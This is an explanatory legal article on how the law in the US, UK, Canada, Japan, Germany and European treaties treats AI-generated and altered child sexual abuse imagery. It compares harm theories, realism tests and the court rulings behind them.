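# Synthetic abuse imagery in law: realism tests, identifiable victims and obscenity

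## What synthetic abuse imagery is and which harms the law cites

Synthetic abuse imagery is sexual imagery of children made or altered with a computer. It is a type of child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images or video showing the sexual abuse of a child. Older statutes use the term "child pornography". Parti and Szabó (2024), in *The Legal Challenges of Realistic and AI-Driven Child Sexual Abuse Material*, attribute the change of term to a worry that the old one plays down the abuse and implies that the child consented. Canada's Criminal Code used the old term until October 2025.

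Lawyers divide synthetic images into two kinds. An altered image is an ordinary picture of a real person that someone has changed to make it sexual; US courts call such images "morphed". A wholly synthetic image depicts no existing person. Both kinds differ from recordings, which are made by photographing or filming a real event. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn calls recordings "photographic" rather than "real" abuse imagery, because computer-made images can also do real harm (*Addressing Computer-Generated Child Sex Abuse Imagery*, 2024).

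A recording of child abuse always has a victim, the child who was abused on camera, so legislators can justify banning it without a theory of how it affects viewers. A computer-made image may have no such victim, and legislators who still want to ban it must then base the ban on a different harm.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, the first international treaty on cybercrime, describes the legal interests behind the bans on recordings of real children and on images made without a real child as "slightly different". The ban on recordings protects children against abuse. The ban on the other images guards against their use to draw children into sexual acts, and against a "subculture favouring child abuse". The difference is larger than "slightly" suggests, because a recording documents a wrong that a particular child has already suffered, while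 the other images pose a risk to children who cannot yet be identified.

For years the difference mattered to few people outside the courts. The committees that oversee the Council of Europe's two treaties on the subject noted in their *Joint statement on AI-generated or altered child sexual exploitation or sexual abuse* (2026) that such images had become significantly more realistic and numerous since the treaties were written.

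### Five test cases

Five cases make it possible to compare countries' rules. All five have the same content, which meets the legal definition of sexually explicit conduct, and they differ only in the image's origin and appearance.

- Case A: a recording of the abuse of a child.
- Case B: a convincing alteration of a real child's ordinary photograph.
- Case C: a crude alteration of the same photograph, which would fool nobody but leaves the child recognisable.
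- Case D: a photorealistic image of no existing child.
- Case E: an obvious drawing of no existing child.

Cases B and C differ only in whether the image looks real, as do D and E, so a rule that separates either pair is a realism test. A rule that separates B from D depends on whether a real child is recognisable. Real files are harder to classify. An edited recording of abuse, for example, still belongs with case A because the abuse took place.

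### Eight theories of harm

A harm theory explains whom an image hurts and how, and lawmakers rely on it to justify a ban. Three documents together contain nearly all the theories in use. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1995* (1996) proposed thirteen findings for the US Congress to adopt, when computer-made photographs were mostly a future possibility. The Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sharpe* (2001) examined five links between possessing the material and the abuse of children. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) lists seven known or potential harms of images made by generative models.

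The most direct theory of harm is that someone abuses a child to make a recording. The Canadian judges called this link "very strong". How realistic an image looks does not determine whether a child was abused to make it. Ó Ciardha and colleagues find that synthetic images can still involve real children when the generative model's training data included recordings of past victims.

A recording of abuse does further injury for as long as it circulates. Parti and Szabó describe victims who dread that strangers will recognise them, and who feel that the abuse never ends while the images are online. This harm depends on whether the image was made by recording abuse, not on whether it looks like a recording.

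An image can harm a recognisable child even if no abuse took place. The Senate committee reasoned that combining a child's face with a sexual scene invades the child's privacy, harms their reputation and can haunt them for years. For this harm to occur, the image must resemble the child, but it need not look like a photograph. Classmates can recognise a child in a crude alteration and be cruel about it. Realism makes the harm worse because people who think the image is authentic will believe the event happened.

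The grooming theory concerns how an adult uses the image to prepare a child for abuse. According to the committee, a reluctant child may give way after seeing other children who seem willing. This depends on the child believing that the other children are real, so the account fits realistic images best. If the images instead work by making the subject familiar, the theory might apply equally to drawings. The committee was inconsistent about realism. Its eighth finding equates computer-made images with photographs where the two are "virtually indistinguishable", but its ninth repeats the point about the danger to children without that condition. Ó Ciardha and colleagues list extortion alongside grooming, because offenders also threaten children with fabricated images of them. That threat depends on the child being recognisable, and it is stronger if other people would believe the picture.

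Researchers disagree most about the theory that the material encourages offenders. The theory has two versions, and the Crown argued both in *Sharpe*: that the material teaches viewers to see abuse as normal, and that it feeds fantasies that some of them act out. Both versions concern the viewer's mind, so in principle neither requires a realistic image. Whether drawings affect viewers as photographs do is a factual question, and the evidence is disputed even for recordings.

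Under the market theory, demand for recordings gives producers a reason to abuse more children, so a ban that shrinks demand protects children. The theory applies to a synthetic image only if it trades in the same market, which requires it to be realistic enough that buyers accept it as equivalent to a recording. But that realism could also undermine the theory, because a perfect substitute at almost no cost could draw buyers away from recordings. Ó Ciardha and colleagues fear the opposite, that a paid trade in synthetic images will sustain demand for recordings.

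Synthetic imagery can obstruct police work and prosecutions only if it is realistic, so obvious drawings do not cause this harm. Investigators who cannot tell a synthetic image from a recording may search for a child who does not exist instead of helping a real one. The Council of Europe's *AI-generated child sexual exploitation and sexual abuse material* (2026), a factsheet for the public, lists harder victim identification among the real-world harms. Pfefferkorn explains that as synthetic images improve, it becomes harder for prosecutors to prove that a given picture shows an actual child.

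The last theory is that the material offends public morals or children as a group, two ideas that often appear together. US obscenity law rests on public morals. Obscenity is sexual material that falls outside free-speech protection under the *Miller* test, which considers prurient appeal, patent offensiveness and lack of serious value. The Senate committee relied on group harm when it argued that sexualised images of any kind teach society to see children as sexual objects. The Canadian court also mentioned preventing harm to social attitudes, but only as a benefit incidental to the law's main purpose. Neither idea requires a realistic image, because a drawing can also degrade or offend.

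Taking each theory's factual claims as true for the sake of argument, it would cover the five cases as follows.

| Harm theory | A: recording | B: convincing alteration | C: crude alteration | D: photorealistic, no real child | E: drawing, no real child |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abuse during production | Yes | No | No | No, unless training data count | No |
| Circulation of a record of abuse | Yes | No | No | No | No |
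| Injury to a recognisable person | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Grooming | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Encouragement of offenders | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Yes | Arguable |
| Support for a market | Yes | Arguable | No | Arguable | No |
| Obstruction of police work | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Public morals, children as a group | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Legal systems disagree about case D. Leaving training data aside, no theory that identifies a particular injured child covers it. The theories that do cover it rest on predictions about what viewers, groomers, buyers or investigators will do, or on moral judgement. The policing row is the only one that matches a realism test exactly, with a yes for B and D and a no for C and E. Yet the judges in *Sharpe* gave help to the police little independent weight. They called it a "positive side-effect" of the possession offence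 and declined to decide whether it could ever justify a criminal offence by itself.

### Making, sharing and keeping

Criminal statutes punish acts that differ in how directly they involve a child. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* to the Lanzarote Convention, its 2007 treaty against the sexual abuse of children, describes each act. Production means creating the material. Distribution means actively passing it on, while offering it or placing it online for others are separate offences. Procuring means obtaining it, for instance by download or purchase. Possession means having it, on paper or on a device. The Lanzarote drafters added an offence of knowingly accessing the material online, to cover people who view it without saving it.

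A country can punish some of these acts but not others. Childlight's *Legal challenges in tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2025), a review of the law in five countries by a child-safety institute in Edinburgh, found that in England and Wales it was a crime to possess or distribute certain non-realistic images but not to make them.

Possession is the hardest of these acts to justify punishing. Someone who produces a recording takes part in the abuse, and someone who distributes it spreads the record, but someone who only keeps an image in private does neither. In *Sharpe*, the Crown therefore had to show that possession itself harms children, apart from any harm caused by manufacture, distribution or use. The Supreme Court of Canada held that the right to possess expressive material is part of freedom of thought, because people use such material to understand what others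 think and to work out their own views. One appeal judge, Southin, had gone further, calling bans on private possession the "hallmark of tyranny" and saying that no government could ever justify them.

The Supreme Court rejected that absolute view. It reasoned that possessors feed the market for which producers abuse children, and that laws against distribution cannot reach private viewing or the use of images in grooming. The trial judge had wanted scientific proof of harm, but the Supreme Court required only a "reasoned apprehension of harm". It saw little risk in two kinds of material: writings and images that a person creates and keeps alone, and private recordings of lawful sexual activity by someone who made them or appears in them. For the first kind, the judges had diaries and drawings in mind, and thought that a work from someone's own imagination was unlikely to change their attitudes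 much. It is far from clear that they would have thought the same of a photorealistic image from a generator.

Synthetic images also weaken the market argument for punishing possession. The Council of Europe's drafters argued that penalising everyone in the chain from producer to possessor would curtail production. If one person generates an image of no existing child and shows it to nobody, there is no separate producer for demand to reward. The case for punishment then has to rest on encouragement, grooming, policing or morals.

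The treaties accommodate this doubt by allowing opt-outs. Governments that join the Cybercrime Convention may decline to punish procuring and possession, and may exempt images that involve no real child. The Lanzarote opt-out is narrower. For images of a non-existent child, it covers production and possession but not distribution. Its drafters warned governments not to use it for "extremely lifelike" images. The 2026 joint statement encourages states to review whether their opt-outs still make sense.

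Even when nobody doubts that a possession offence is valid, its breadth can make a mandatory sentence unconstitutional. In *Quebec v. Senneville* (2025), a majority of the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the mandatory one-year prison term for possession. The majority pointed out that the offence covered both a collector of thousands of files and an 18-year-old who keeps one unrequested image of a 17-year-old.

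### Four legal positions

Legislatures and courts have settled on four ways to decide which images to punish, and many countries combine them. US obscenity law does not fit neatly into any one of them, since it can cover an image of a child who does not exist, but only if the image is obscene under the *Miller* test.

- Harm to a real child: the ban covers only images whose making hurt an actual child, broadly the line that the US Supreme Court drew in 2002.
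- Realism: an image that passes for a photograph counts as one, as with the "pseudo-photograph" in UK law.
- Recognisable child: the ban applies when a real individual is identifiable, a condition in two of New Zealand's statutes.
- Depiction ban: what the image shows is enough, whether or not it looks real or shows a real person, as in Canada.

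## The view that only harm to a real child justifies the ban

The narrowest legal position is that only harm to a real child justifies making abuse imagery a crime. The US Supreme Court has defended this view most fully, on free speech grounds. Japan's courts reached a similar rule by interpreting a statute.

One attraction of the position is that courts decide, as a matter of fact, whether someone hurt a real child to make the image or whether its circulation hurts that child now. Courts that rely on the theories of encouragement and grooming instead punish a person for what he or somebody else might do later. Another attraction is that judges don't have to assess a picture's message or merit, at least outside obscenity law. Robert Corn-Revere, writing for the Cato Institute, calls this position the traditional conception, under which the material is illegal because producers abuse actual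 children to make it.

The position also leaves people free to portray abuse in order to condemn or understand it. Hamilton (2002) argued in *The Supreme Court Gets It Right in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* that speech about child abuse is more likely to remedy abuse than to perpetuate it. This is a good argument for protecting novels and films, but a much weaker one for protecting a photorealistic image with no story around it.

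### Why recordings lost protection

Paul Ferber ran a Manhattan bookshop and sold two films of children to an undercover police officer. A jury acquitted him of promoting an obscene performance but convicted him under a companion law that did not require obscenity. At the time, 47 states had laws against producing such material, but only 20, including New York, banned distributing it whether or not it was obscene. New York's highest court overturned the conviction, partly because the law could also reach medical books and serious educational works.

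When the case reached Washington, Robert Pitler, arguing for New York, told the US Supreme Court that obscenity laws generally protect the viewer, whereas this law protected the children in the film. The justices agreed. The US Supreme Court's *New York v. Ferber* (1982) placed recordings of children's sexual conduct outside free-speech protection, obscene or not, for five reasons:

1. Using children as subjects damages their physical, emotional and mental health, and the Court accepted the legislature's judgement on this.
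2. The *Miller* test for obscenity is a poor remedy, because a work's offence to community standards has no bearing on whether someone hurt a child to make it.
3. Advertising and selling the material give producers an economic motive for a crime that is illegal throughout the country.
4. The value of such performances and photographs is "exceedingly modest, if not *de minimis*".
5. Earlier decisions had already placed some classes of speech outside constitutional protection, so adding this one broke with nothing.

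The reasons based on injury to the child and the profit motive apply only if a real child was photographed or filmed. The reason based on the material's low value could also apply to an equally explicit drawing. Low value alone would therefore have supported a ban on wholly synthetic images too, but the justices did not rely on it alone. They also remarked that a writer or film-maker who needed such a scene could use an adult who looked younger, or a simulation. The decision that removed free-speech protection from recordings thus treated imitation as the lawful alternative.

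Unlike Ferber, who was a seller, Clyde Osborne only kept four photographs at home. An Ohio court sentenced him to six months in prison. He relied on *Stanley v. Georgia*, the 1969 ruling that protects the private possession of obscene material. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the US Supreme Court answered that Georgia had wanted to protect Stanley's mind from the material, while Ohio wanted to protect the children in it.

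The justices gave three reasons for letting Ohio punish possession. Penalties reduce demand, and Ohio said that much of the trade had gone underground since 1982, beyond the reach of laws against producers and sellers. The threat of prosecution also encourages owners to destroy pictures that would otherwise haunt the children for years. And some evidence suggested that offenders show the pictures to other children to groom them. Osborne still won a new trial, because it was unclear whether the jury had found every element of the offence.

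The grooming argument in *Osborne* fits poorly with the view that only harm to the depicted child counts, because a groomed child is usually not the child in the photograph, and a convincing fake might work just as well for grooming. In 2002, the justices described *Osborne* as resting on concern for the children who took part. That is a fair account of its emphasis, since the opinion mentioned grooming last and only as a further reason to want recordings destroyed, but it is not the only possible reading.

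### The 2002 ruling

The Child Pornography Prevention Act of 1996 extended the federal ban beyond images of real children to any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. A first offence of possession carried up to five years in prison, and other offences up to fifteen. An adult-film trade association sued, along with the publisher of a book on nudism, a painter of nudes and a photographer. Four federal appeals courts upheld the Act, but the one that heard this case struck down the disputed parts.

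In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the US Supreme Court agreed with the Ninth Circuit. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, began by noting that the Act took no account of a work's value or whether it offended anyone, so it could apply to a Renaissance painting of a mythological scene or a film of *Romeo and Juliet*. His modern examples were *Traffic* and *American Beauty*, both recent Academy Award winners. These two are weaker examples than they seem, because the films used adult actors and a ban limited to computer-made images would not have covered them. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor would have limited the ban in roughly that way.

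Kennedy's main argument does apply to computer-made images. In *Ferber*, the Court had allowed a ban because distributing the material spread a lasting record of a child's abuse and made that abuse profitable. A wholly synthetic image "records no crime and creates no victims by its production". The government replied that such images could still lead to abuse, and that the Court had found little value in child pornography in *Ferber*. The majority called the causal link "contingent and indirect", because any harm depended on a later crime that might never happen. It also said that the Court in *Ferber* had judged the material by how it was made, not by its message.

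The Court also struck down a ban on material that anyone had promoted as showing minors. Once someone had promoted a film that way, the ban applied to it permanently, so a later owner could commit a crime by possessing it even if he knew the claim was false.

### Four government arguments and the answers to them

Government lawyers had four further arguments, each of which corresponds to one of the indirect harm theories.

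Defenders of the ban said that offenders might use wholly synthetic images to seduce children. Kennedy replied that offenders can also misuse cartoons, video games and candy, and nobody would expect a ban on those. The state may punish an adult who gives unsuitable material to a child, but it may not ban that material for all adults because some of it could reach children. The groomer's conduct is already a crime, whatever picture he uses. This reply works well against a ban on possession, since a person can possess an image without ever approaching a child. The comparison with candy is weaker, because candy has other uses and a realistic image could mislead a child about what other children do.

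The majority rejected on principle the claim that such images whet offenders' appetites. A "mere tendency" to encourage crime does not justify banning speech, and the government may not legislate to control private thoughts. The Court's earlier decisions required the state to show a direct connection between the speech and imminent illegal conduct, and the majority found only a remote one. A year earlier, the Supreme Court of Canada had required much less, a "reasoned apprehension of harm". The different standards of proof account for much of the difference between the two countries' laws.

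The government argued that people trade synthetic images and recordings together, so tolerating one sustains the market for the other. The majority found this "somewhat implausible". It reasoned that if the two were indistinguishable, synthetic images would drive out recordings, because few producers would risk prison for abusing a child when a computer could supply the same picture. Kennedy added that the market theory did not fit in any case, because punishing the sale of recordings takes the profit out of child abuse, but making a wholly synthetic image involves no underlying crime.

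The substitution argument depends on buyers caring only about how an image looks. Some may want a recording because the abuse in it is real, and cheap fakes would not reduce their demand.

Finally, the government argued that if experts cannot tell a synthetic image from a recording, a ban on recordings works only if it also covers synthetic images. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, had argued in its brief that easing the government's burden of proof is not a compelling reason to punish speech. The majority took a similar view and said that the government's reasoning "turns the First Amendment upside down". It held that the state may not suppress lawful speech as a means of suppressing unlawful speech, and that a lawful image does not lose its protection by resembling an unlawful one.

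As a fallback, government lawyers suggested reading the Act as shifting the burden of proof to defendants, since it let some of them escape conviction by showing that the producer had used only adults. The US Supreme Court saw serious difficulties in this. Someone who did not make a film may have no way to find out who acted in it, and the producer of an old film may have kept no records. The defence was also not available to anyone charged with possession, or to people who made their images by computer, even if they could prove that no child was involved. The majority did not decide whether a defence that covered these defendants would make a similar law constitutional.

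### The opening for new evidence

The majority also left open what evidence would be enough to justify a ban. It said that the government could not ban the images for encouraging offenders without a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" to the abuse of children, but gave no figure or method for judging that connection. Congress could presumably return with better evidence, but "stronger" and "more direct" mean different things. A large study might find that people who view synthetic images go on to offend more often, which would make the connection stronger. It would not necessarily make the connection more direct, because each offence would still depend on a viewer's later decision.

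The government has not made much use of the opening either. In *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), published by LAW.co, a federal appeals court noted that prosecutors had only restated the arguments from 2002.

Evidence that a model was trained on recordings of abuse would fit the position better, because it would link the model's output to real victims through production, which is where the Court looked for harm in *Ferber*. Kennedy's statement that synthetic images create no victims would then need qualification, though it is hard to say how much. One recording among millions of training pictures contributes little to any particular output, and a prosecutor might struggle to show that it affected a given image.

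### Japan's requirement of an existing child

Japan's law on child prostitution and child pornography defines a child as a person under 18, and child pornography as photographs, electronic storage media and other objects that visibly depict a child in one of several listed ways. The definition does not expressly require the child to exist. The defence lawyer Toru Okumura reproduces the wording in slides on how prosecutors prove that a depicted child is real (*Proving Childhood and Real Existence under Japan's Child Pornography Law*, 2025).

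The requirement that the child be real comes from judges' interpretation of the law. In its *Decision concerning the meaning of the term "child pornography"* (2020), the Supreme Court of Japan held that the law covers only depictions of a child who exists. The Court was interpreting the law as it stood before a 2014 amendment, but the amended definition in Okumura's slides has the same structure.

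The defendant, a designer, used image-editing software to make computer graphics from old photo books and sold the graphics online in two collections totalling 34 images. According to Ueda's commentary on computer graphics based on photographs of real children, the trial court found only three of the images punishable and gave him a suspended one-year prison term and a fine. In 2017 the Tokyo High Court acquitted him over one collection and reduced the sentence to a fine of 300,000 yen, then about US$2,600.

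The defence denied that the statute covered the pictures. Maeda (2020), in *Whether Computer-Drawn Images Count as "Child Pornography"*, explains that they could pass for photographs, but that the defence said a computer drawing was not a "photograph". The defence also objected that the trial court had punished depictions of children who did not exist, and had not required the maker to depict a child directly. This point was arguable because, by Okumura's account, the designer reworked the old photographs in his head into compositions he thought ideal.

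Sherman (2017), in *Japan's 1st CG Child 'Pornography' Defendant Sentenced to 300,000-Yen Fine After Appeal*, quotes the High Court's presiding judge, Yoshifumi Asayama, as saying that computer graphics count as child pornography when they faithfully draw a real child whom viewers can recognise. Under this test the method of reproduction does not matter, because a careful copy of a photograph still shows the child who posed for it.

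The three source photographs came from books first published between 1982 and 1984, before the 1999 statute, so every child in them had grown up by December 2009, when the designer saved his versions. Asayama upheld a conviction but, Sherman reports, presumed that pictures from such old sources infringed no child's rights. That presumption is odd under a law that requires a real child. The American reasoning better explains the conviction, because a sexual record of someone's childhood can still hurt that person in adulthood.

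The Japanese rule is also easier to change than the American one. In the United States, Congress cannot reverse a constitutional ruling with an ordinary statute. The Supreme Court of Japan treated the defence's constitutional complaints as ordinary disputes about the statute and the facts, so its decision does not stop parliament from trying to widen the law. Some legislators had already shown interest in this. A bill described in *Outline of the Bill to Amend the Child Pornography Act* (2013) called for research into whether manga, animation and computer graphics that resemble abuse imagery are connected with violations of children's rights. The government would have reviewed the results after about three years.

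### The five test cases

The table applies three versions of the position. The strict version bans an image only if someone abused a child to make it. The US column excludes obscenity law.

| Case | Strict version | United States after 2002 | Japan after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: recording | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B: convincing alteration | No | Yes | Unsettled |
| C: crude alteration | No | Probably | Unsettled |
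| D: photorealistic, no real child | No, unless training data count | No | No |
| E: drawing, no real child | No | No | No |

The altered images show that "harm to a real child" is ambiguous. Nobody abused the child in case B to make the picture, but the picture can still humiliate that child. The 1996 Act had a separate ban on altered images of identifiable children, and the ACLU's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Another Attempt by Congress to Restrict Free Speech* notes that the challengers did not contest it. Kennedy therefore did not rule on that ban, but he said that such images involve the interests of real children and are in that sense closer to those in *Ferber*. This suggests that he would accept injury to a child's reputation or privacy, as well as abuse on camera, as grounds for a ban.

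In Japan the answer depends on what counts as depicting an existing child. The designer copied photographs in which real children had posed without clothes, so his pictures were close to case A. In case B the child is real but never took the pose. A court could find that the picture shows an existing child, or that the body and scene are not those of any real person, and the 2020 decision does not settle which. Case C is even harder to prosecute if Asayama's demand for a faithful drawing applies.

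Cases D and E have the same result in every column. The position has no realism test, so a picture that could deceive a forensic expert gets the same treatment as a cartoon.

### The objection from cheap realism

Critics find that result hard to accept in case D. They say the US Supreme Court set its rule when convincing fakes were rare enough for it to treat them as harmless. The appeals judges in *Anderegg* had "some misgivings" of this sort but followed the precedent.

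The objection is partly unfair to the 2002 majority. Congress had legislated against images that it expected to be indistinguishable from photographs, and government lawyers told the Court that such images were already part of the same market as recordings. In answering the market argument, Kennedy began by supposing that the two kinds of image were identical, and in answering the argument about proof, he supposed that experts could not tell them apart. The majority therefore did consider perfect fakes, though it did not have to consider them in very large numbers.

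The number of images affects some of the four answers more than others. The answers on grooming and encouragement are rules about whom the state may punish for somebody's future crime, and they apply equally to one image or a million. The answer on the market is a forecast that researchers can now check. If Kennedy was right, almost free synthetic images should be displacing recordings of real abuse.

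This view is weakest on the problem of proof. The rule that a lawful image keeps its protection when it resembles an unlawful one is sound as far as it goes, since resemblance alone injures nobody. But the view also depends on courts being able to convict people who possess recordings of real abuse. If any defendant could plausibly claim that his pictures came from a generator, and prosecutors could not disprove it, the law would stop protecting the children whose abuse justified it.

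Defenders can reply that criminal law always resolves doubt against the state, and that the alternative would imprison some people for images that hurt no one. This reply is persuasive when few cases are doubtful, but much less so if most recordings become doubtful. The majority did not say how many failed prosecutions it would tolerate before accepting a narrower ban on realistic images.

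## The view that a realistic image should be treated as real

Many legislatures have banned convincing imitations along with recordings so that prosecutors do not have to prove that the child in an image exists. This can be difficult to prove because police often do not know who the child in a recording is. The argument for such a ban can succeed even if the imitation itself hurts nobody.

British law similarly makes it a crime to make, import or sell an imitation firearm that is "indistinguishable, for all practical purposes" from a real one. The comparison only partly supports the argument, because a fake gun frightens whoever faces it, while a synthetic image on a laptop confuses nobody until someone else sees it. This ban also does not cover keeping an imitation gun at home, whereas most laws with a realism test for abuse imagery do punish possession.

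### What Thomas and O'Connor foresaw

Two members of the U.S. Supreme Court took the problem of proof more seriously in 2002 than Justice Kennedy did. Justice Clarence Thomas voted to strike down the ban, but he thought the difficulty of prosecution was the government's "most persuasive" reason for it. He objected that the government could show that defendants claimed their pictures were computer-generated, but could not name one whom a court had acquitted on that ground. Thomas wrote that if technology ever made it impossible to prove that the children were real, Congress should be free to regulate synthetic images, provided the law included a suitable defence or some other narrow limit.

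Justice O'Connor would have upheld the ban on computer-made images straight away. She read "appears to be" as "virtually indistinguishable from", which left cartoons and statues outside the ban. To show how quickly computer graphics were improving, she pointed to the animated film *Final Fantasy: The Spirits Within*, released the year before. She thought Congress did not have to wait for the harm to happen. Chief Justice William Rehnquist and Justice Antonin Scalia joined this part of her opinion. In all, at least four of the nine justices thought that a ban on wholly synthetic images could be constitutional in some circumstances.

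The First Circuit had already read the statute her way in *U.S. v. Hilton* (1999), when it upheld the same ban by telling juries to ask whether an unsuspecting viewer would think the picture showed an actual person under 18.

Thomas set the more useful condition because it can be met with evidence. Prosecutors would have to show that they were losing cases. O'Connor relied on a forecast that turned out to be right about the technology. But a rule that lets Congress ban speech based on a forecast also has to work when the forecast is wrong.

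### The PROTECT Act of 2003

The House of Representatives passed a replacement bill on 25 June 2002, ten weeks after the ruling, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography*. Congress finally enacted a replacement, the PROTECT Act, in April 2003.

Its findings are mostly about proof, because Congress was legislating against the courtroom defence that an image might not show a real child. Congress found that after the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, struck down the ban in 1999, federal prosecutors there brought only the clearest cases, generally those where they could identify the child or trace the image's origin. It also found that files change as people copy and convert them, so even an expert may not be able to say for certain that a picture shows a real child. Congress expected that computers would soon be able to generate realistic images of children,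 if they could not already. But it conceded that there was no substantial evidence that any abuse imagery then in circulation had been made without real children.

The federal definition, which Justia reproduces, has three branches:

- Branch A covers a depiction whose production involved a real minor.
- Branch B covers a digital or computer-generated image that "is, or is indistinguishable from," one of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct.
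- Branch C covers a depiction that someone has altered so that an identifiable minor appears to be engaging in such conduct.

Branch B replaced the "appears to be" wording that the Supreme Court had struck down. It covers only digital images and uses a narrower list of sexual conduct than the other two branches.

The federal code, as published by GovInfo, defines "indistinguishable" as "virtually indistinguishable", meaning that an ordinary person viewing the depiction would conclude that it shows an actual minor engaged in the conduct. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings, however lifelike. Branch B therefore doesn't cover a realistic painting, but it may cover the same picture made with a computer.

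This test fits awkwardly with the argument for it. Prosecutors have a problem of proof when even their own experts cannot show that a child is real, but the statutory test depends on what an ordinary viewer would think. Branch B therefore covers images that an ordinary viewer would take for real but an expert could identify as synthetic, even though these cause no difficulty at trial. If the ban is meant to help enforcement, a test based on what experts can distinguish would be better.

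In the 2003 Act, Congress widened the defence that the Court had found too narrow and extended it to possession. A defendant can now escape conviction by proving that everyone shown was an adult, or that nobody used an actual minor to produce the image. He cannot rely on the absence of a real minor if prosecutors charge the picture under branch C as an alteration showing an identifiable child. He must also give notice of the defence at least 14 days before trial, including the substance of any expert evidence he plans to use.

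A wholly synthetic image therefore falls within the wording of the federal definition, but a defendant who can prove that it is synthetic can avoid conviction. People who made the image themselves and kept the software and records can prove this most easily, while someone who downloaded the same file from a stranger may not know how it was made. The defence thus favours the maker over the person who merely possesses a copy, although criminal law usually treats makers more severely. If a model was trained on recordings of abuse, a court would also have to decide whether an image generated with it was produced "using" an actual minor, a question Congress had no reason to consider in 2003.

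The Supreme Court has never decided whether branch B is constitutional. The fuller defence addresses the majority's objection about who could use it, but does little about the other objection, that an innocent possessor may be unable to find the evidence.

### Offering an image as real

The PROTECT Act also makes it an offence to advertise, offer or request material in a way that shows the person believes it depicts an actual minor, or intends somebody else to believe so. The same offence covers obscene depictions of minors. Liability does not depend on what an image looks like or on whether one exists.

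In 2004 Michael Williams offered in an internet chat room to swap pictures that he described as showing himself with his young daughter. A Secret Service agent replied. Williams later posted a link to seven pictures of real children, and agents found at least 22 more images on his computers. He admitted both the offer and the possession but challenged the law against such offers. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court upheld that law by seven votes to two. Scalia, writing for the majority, reasoned that an offer to make an illegal transaction has no free-speech protection, even when the material turns out to be fake.

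Scalia was careful to leave the 2002 ruling in place. Someone who offers a photorealistic image that depicts no existing child commits this crime if he presents it as a recording of a real child, but not if he says it is synthetic, even though the file is the same.

Justice David Souter, who dissented with Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought that this still undermined the 2002 ruling, because prosecutors could charge the proposal instead of the picture and never have to prove that a child was real. He was right about the effect, but it is less clear that the effect is a fault, since a person who promises a recording of abuse is trying to profit from the market that the ban on recordings exists to suppress.

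This is the neatest American solution to the problem of proof, because a jury needs only the defendant's words. But traders can easily evade it by describing all their material, including real recordings, as computer-made, which leaves prosecutors with the same problem of proof. It also doesn't cover collectors who say nothing.

### The British pseudo-photograph

The United Kingdom settled the matter in 1994, eight years before the American ruling. *Part VII Obscenity and Pornography and Videos*, part of an Act passed that year, amended the existing law on indecent photographs and introduced the "pseudo-photograph", an image that "appears to be a photograph", whether made with computer graphics "or otherwise howsoever". Under that last phrase, a painting can qualify if it is realistic enough, which it cannot under the American definition.

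The British test is whether an image looks like a photograph, while the American test is whether it looks like a depiction of a real minor and a real act. The results usually match, but an image would meet the British test and probably fail the American one if it looked exactly like a photograph but showed something so impossible that no viewer would believe it happened.

The law treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it conveys, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. For a photograph of a real person, the *Protection of Children Act 1978* instead lets the court infer age from "the evidence as a whole". A child meant someone under 16 until Parliament raised the limit to 18 in 2003. In *R v Land*, the Court of Appeal held that jurors do not need an expert to tell them whether the person in a picture is a child.

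It is no defence in English law that the child does not exist, whereas an American jury may acquit a man who proves that his image is synthetic. English prosecutors can allege a "photograph or pseudo-photograph" without showing which it is, so the problem of proving that an image is real hardly arises.

The offence is also broad in what counts as "making" a pseudo-photograph. Two men appealed against convictions for making, one after opening an email attachment and the other after downloading an image. In 2002 the Court of Appeal held, in *Regina v Graham Westgarth Smith, Mike Jayson*, that either act could amount to making if the person knew that the image was, or was likely to be, an indecent image of a child. Making carries up to ten years in prison, against five for simple possession, so a viewer can face the more serious charge even when the image shows no real child.

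English courts have also had to decide how convincing an imitation must be. Swan Turton's *Sticky tape doesn't make a pseudo-photograph* describes a defendant who had taped part of one photograph onto another. Magistrates convicted him, but the High Court disagreed, because an object that plainly consists of two pieces of paper does not appear to be a photograph. The judges added that a photocopy of the same object might. The decision follows the wording of the law, but that wording has little to do with the child, since photocopying the object changes neither whom it shows nor how it might hurt her.

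Parliament extended the definition of a photograph in 2008 to include tracings and other images derived from photographs, so the taped picture might well be a crime today. Because the extension depends on where an image came from, it can cover material that looks nothing like a photograph. The law is settled for convincing images. In *R v Jaycock* (2024), a man had put children's faces on images of adults. According to the Public Defender Service's *Sentencing*, the dispute was whether his conduct counted as production or possession for sentencing.

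### "Realistic" in Europe

The European Union's Directive 2011/93 requires member states to criminalise "realistic images" of a child engaged in sexually explicit conduct, or of a child's sexual organs, for primarily sexual purposes. It does not define "realistic" or say who should judge whether an image is realistic, so national courts have to decide. A separate part of the definition covers any person "appearing to be a child", but member states may exempt a performer who was in fact 18 or over.

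Section 184b of Germany's Criminal Code, which applies to children under 14, uses the word *wirklichkeitsnah*, "close to reality". Parliament added the word in 1997 to deal with difficulties of proof. It is usually read to cover an event if an average observer cannot rule out that it happened. This test is easier to meet than the American one, because an image that leaves the viewer unsure is *wirklichkeitsnah* but not "indistinguishable".

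The German test also varies with the act:

- Distribution to the public is a crime whether or not the content is realistic. The penalty is six months to ten years if the event is real or close to reality, and three months to five years if it is neither.
- Giving one other person access is a crime under this section only if the event is real or close to reality.
- Possession has the same condition, and carries three months to five years.
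- Production for its own sake, with no plan to distribute, is a crime only if the event is real.

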